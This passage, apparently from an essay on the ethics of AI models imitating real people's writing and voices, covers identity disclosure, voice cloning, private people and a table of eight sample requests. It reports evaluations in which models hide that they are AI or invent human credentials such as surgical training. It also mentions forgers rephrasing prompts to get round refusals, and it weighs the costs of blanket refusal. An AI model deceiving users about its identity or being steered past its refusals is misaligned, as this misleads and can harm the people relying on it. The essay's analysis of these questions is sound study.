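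These scores overstate the quality of the imitation. The model was trained to score well on the same program that marked the final stories, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this program may partly respond to vocabulary and subject matter. Each version also took its style from a single novel. The Dickens version was based only on *A Tale of Two Cities*, and it still had trouble with that book's French phrases.

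Exaggerated claims about an imitation's accuracy can mislead people who learn from it. A student who believes that the model writes exactly like Dickens may attribute the model's habits to him in an essay. Irvin found the same harm in Van Meegeren's forged Vermeers.

The norm requires a model to be accurate about how close its imitations are. A model with good evidence that an imitation is close can say so, and it needs to mention the limits only when somebody is likely to rely on the likeness. Users could reasonably complain that constant modesty is annoying and sometimes wrong, since trained writers preferred fine-tuned imitations of novelists to other trained writers' attempts. In their ethics statement, Liu and colleagues say their stories approximate stylistic patterns and don't impersonate individuals, and they want clear disclosure that a machine wrote them. Applying that caution to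 everyday conversations is an inference from their statement.

### Answer when someone sincerely asks who is speaking

*Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a model should say it is an AI whenever a user directly asks. It recommends that developers build this behavior into the model itself, because app companies can leave out an on-screen notice. To allow role play, it distinguishes questions about identity from questions about role, so a model must answer "Are you a human?" truthfully but may say yes to "Are you my girlfriend?"

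This distinction is hard to apply to imitations of real people. "Are you really Lincoln?" sounds like a question about a role, but a sincere yes would also imply that the speaker is human. It seems safest to treat it as a question about identity whenever the user may be serious, though this goes a little beyond the proposal.

Current models can't be relied on to disclose that they are AI, even when asked directly. *RealityTest* (2026), an evaluation from the UK AI Security Institute, gave models roles such as a bank's customer service agent and had them answer questions that real people had written or recorded. When the question was direct, the 17 text models disclosed that they were AI between 8% and 92% of the time, depending on the model, and six speech models did so between 10% and 57% of the time. A single instruction to conceal it brought even the best models below 30%. *AI Identity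 Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) tested 16 open-weight models and found that some described medical school and surgical training when asked how they had acquired their knowledge.

The main objection is that a model that breaks character at every hint of doubt would ruin the role-play. The hints are also hard to interpret. Only 31% of the responses in *RealityTest* included a direct question about whether the speaker was an AI. Another 18% included a question about the speaker's life, such as "Are you married?" A child who asks an imitation Lincoln this probably wants to hear about Mary Todd, but someone who asks it on a dating site may be checking whether the other person exists.

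When a model should break character depends partly on who set up the role. If the user did, the model can stay in character until there is some sign of real doubt, but if somebody else did, it should explain itself much sooner, because the user may never have agreed to any pretence. This too is an inference from the performance view's requirement that the audience share the pretence.

### Take more care with voices and private people

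A cloned voice needs more caution than written prose because listeners often take it for the real person's and have no byline to check. OpenAI forbids using someone's voice or photorealistic image without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". The rule covers only uses that both lack consent and could mislead people about what is authentic, so an obvious impression might not need permission.

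Private people also need extra care, because strangers don't know how they write and a false statement under their name may be most of what a search for them turns up. Correcting it can also be expensive. The writer whose identity the content farm stole spent about two weeks' minimum wage on lawyers, according to AlgorithmWatch. The farm then renamed the profile and used a lawyer's identity instead.

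Bukingolts distinguishes private figures from public ones and suggests that an imitation could begin to count as an authorised representative if the person consented, controlled its use and received fair payment. That standard is sensible for a commercial voice clone but far too strict for a family joke, such as a birthday toast written in an uncle's style. For text like that, taking more care can just mean asking who will read it.

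### Eight requests

The verdicts in the table are inferences from the seven norms and don't come from any organisation's published rules.

| Request | Verdict | Rests mainly on | Where the four views disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A parody-contest entry | Write it, and mention that the judges may expect a human's work | honesty | Only the close-imitation view objects, and only if the entrant hides the model's role |
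| A speech for a consenting politician | Write it for the politician to check and approve | consent | Very little, since audiences expect speechwriters |
| An email in a manager's style | Write it for the manager, or for others if every recipient will know | honesty and harm | If an employee sends it unsigned, the close-imitation view objects more readily than the false-attribution view |
| A chat with Lincoln | Play him, but step out for a sincere question | honesty | Very little, because he died so long ago |
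| A column in a living writer's manner | Write one under the user's own name, but not a regular substitute for the writer's column | consent and harm | The consent view may object even if no reader is fooled |
| A message in a dead parent's voice | Write text for people who will know, and clone the voice only if the parent agreed | consent and harm | If everyone knows, only the consent view objects |
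| A "lost" story by a famous author | Write the story, but not false evidence that it is genuine | honesty | All four condemn a sale as genuine, but only the consent view might object to an open imitation |
| Editing advice "from" a novelist | Use the novelist's recorded views and present the rest as the model's own | honesty, and consent if a company sells it | The performance view excuses open pretence but not a false report of the novelist's opinion |

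It is easy to judge whether the politician's speech is honest, but harder to judge whether policy allows it. OpenAI bans the use of its services for political campaigning, which presumably rules out a speech for an election rally, whatever the politician has agreed to, but not a speech for the opening of a library.

One of Bukingolts's examples of a useful imitation is a busy manager who has a model draft emails in the manager's own style. Colleagues who receive the emails may think the manager chose every word, but they mainly need to know that the manager stands behind the emails, and a manager who reads each one before sending it does.

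An employee might ask a model for an email in their manager's style to practise for a difficult meeting, which is harmless, or to send to the accounts department to get a payment approved. Bukingolts notes that criminals already impersonate managers to authorise large transfers. The model can't tell these requests apart by the email's style, but it often can by the contents. If the email contains new bank details and asks the recipient to keep the matter quiet, the model should refuse unless it has good evidence that the manager is asking.

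Suppose a user asks for a column about school lunches in the style of a well-known living columnist, and plans to print it in a parents' newsletter under the user's own name. Defenders of the false-attribution view would not object, because the column carries the user's name. On the performance view, there is nothing to excuse, because nobody claims to be the columnist. Defenders of the close-imitation view might worry that readers will admire the user for a voice somebody else developed, though most readers of a parents' newsletter will be more interested in the subject than the style.

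The columnist might still object, and the strength of her objection depends on how many columns are imitated. A single imitation costs her nothing, so the model should write it. But if a local paper cancels her syndicated column and prints a weekly imitation instead, she loses her fee, even if the paper labels every imitation. The model should decline to write those. Like the objection to the AI thriller, this refusal is based on fairness to her, not honesty. The Authors Guild's advice against imitations that harm another writer's work supports much the same distinction.

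A woman whose mother has died asks a model for a short message in her mother's voice, to read aloud at her wedding. If she means her mother's writing style, the imitation need not deceive anyone, because she knows who wrote the message and can tell the guests. The content is harder. If the mother never met the groom, a line saying how much she likes him would be an invented opinion, though the daughter may want that line most. The model could leave praise of the groom to someone who has met him and base the message on what the daughter remembers her mother saying about marriage.

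If a user wants a recording in her mother's cloned voice, other people's feelings matter too, and her brother might walk out when he hears it. When people used OpenAI's video generator to make clips of Robin Williams, his daughter Zelda called them "disgusting" and "not what he'd want", SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. OpenAI had also paused videos of Martin Luther King Jr., citing "disrespectful depictions".

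All the wedding guests would know that the mother was dead, so the objections to the recording concern consent and harm. The model can help if she agreed to it before she died, but written text is the better choice if nobody asked her. Sending a recording to a grandmother with dementia who believes her daughter is still alive would also deceive her, even if it was meant kindly.

In 1922 a suitcase of Hemingway's early manuscripts disappeared from a Paris railway station. A user might ask a model to write one of the missing stories. If it is for a novel about a student who finds the suitcase, the model can write the story and even the yellowed label on the case. But the model should stop if the user asks which paper would survive laboratory testing, or asks for an email to an auction house, because a novelist has no use for either.

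The novelist McKenna (2024), in *Ego-Surfing for Self-Defence in 2024*, reports that scammers impersonate writers and create supposedly new stories in popular series that ended long ago. Living authors have more to lose from such stories, as Jane Friedman had when fake books were sold under her name.

A user who privately asks for editing advice in the novelist's style can get the kind of answer suggested for the student with the short story. A company that puts the novelist's name on its advice also needs permission, and it can't treat silence as agreement. Angwin learned only through another journalist's reporting that Grammarly was using her name, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grammarly Sued Over Feature Touting Unwitting ‘Expert’ Feedback* (2026).

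### Refusing everyone, or judging each case

A company could avoid most of these decisions by having its model refuse any request to imitate a named person, much as ChatGPT did with many authors in July 2026.

The best argument for a flat refusal is predictability. Explaining its *Model Spec* in March 2026, OpenAI said that as AI systems become more capable, "people and institutions need clearer expectations" of how they will behave. A novelist can understand such a rule, and anyone can check in a minute whether it still applies.

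Case-by-case decisions are harder to check, and models may not make them consistently. In *RealityTest*, the wording of the question accounted for 26% of the variation in whether text models disclosed that they were AI, while the choice of model accounted for 18%. If decisions about imitation are as sensitive to wording, a forger can keep rephrasing a request until it works.

But a blanket refusal to imitate real people would stop the contest entry, the chat with Lincoln, the wedding message and the teacher's handout along with the forged manuscript. It would especially hinder satirists, because a satire of a politician usually has to name the politician. It would also block homage like Byatt's Dickinson poems.

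A refusal hinders the forger much less, since describing Hemingway's style without naming him may be enough to get around it. A determined forger can also train a model privately. Liu and colleagues trained theirs with four graphics processors, which are expensive but can be rented. Refusals haven't been very predictable either, since ChatGPT imitated Dickens in one test that July and refused in another.

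Bukingolts recommends targeted measures instead of prohibition. A system that detects an attempt to imitate a particular person could respond in steps, from a warning or an extra confirmation to checking for consent and limiting what the user can do. Bukingolts admits that people could still switch to a less careful product. Google's and OpenAI's policies also require judgement, because whether an imitation is done "in order to deceive" or "could confuse authenticity" depends on the circumstances.

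It is probably best for models to follow a few fixed rules and use judgement for everything else. A model should never claim to be human when someone sincerely asks. It should never present an invented quotation as real, supply false evidence of a work's origin for use outside fiction, or clone a private person's voice without permission. Honest users would rarely need any of these things, so weighing each case would gain little. Almost all requests to imitate a writing style fall outside these rules and can be judged individually.

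When a model is unsure whether an imitation is legitimate, it should consider the harm a mistake could do. If it refuses to write a page in Hemingway's style for a teacher, the class loses an exercise. If it writes the page for a dealer who plans to sell it as an original, the dealer still has to find old paper and a gullible buyer. That is a good reason to write the page. Imitating a father's voice to ask his daughter for her front door code is different, because she may give out the code before anyone can warn her.
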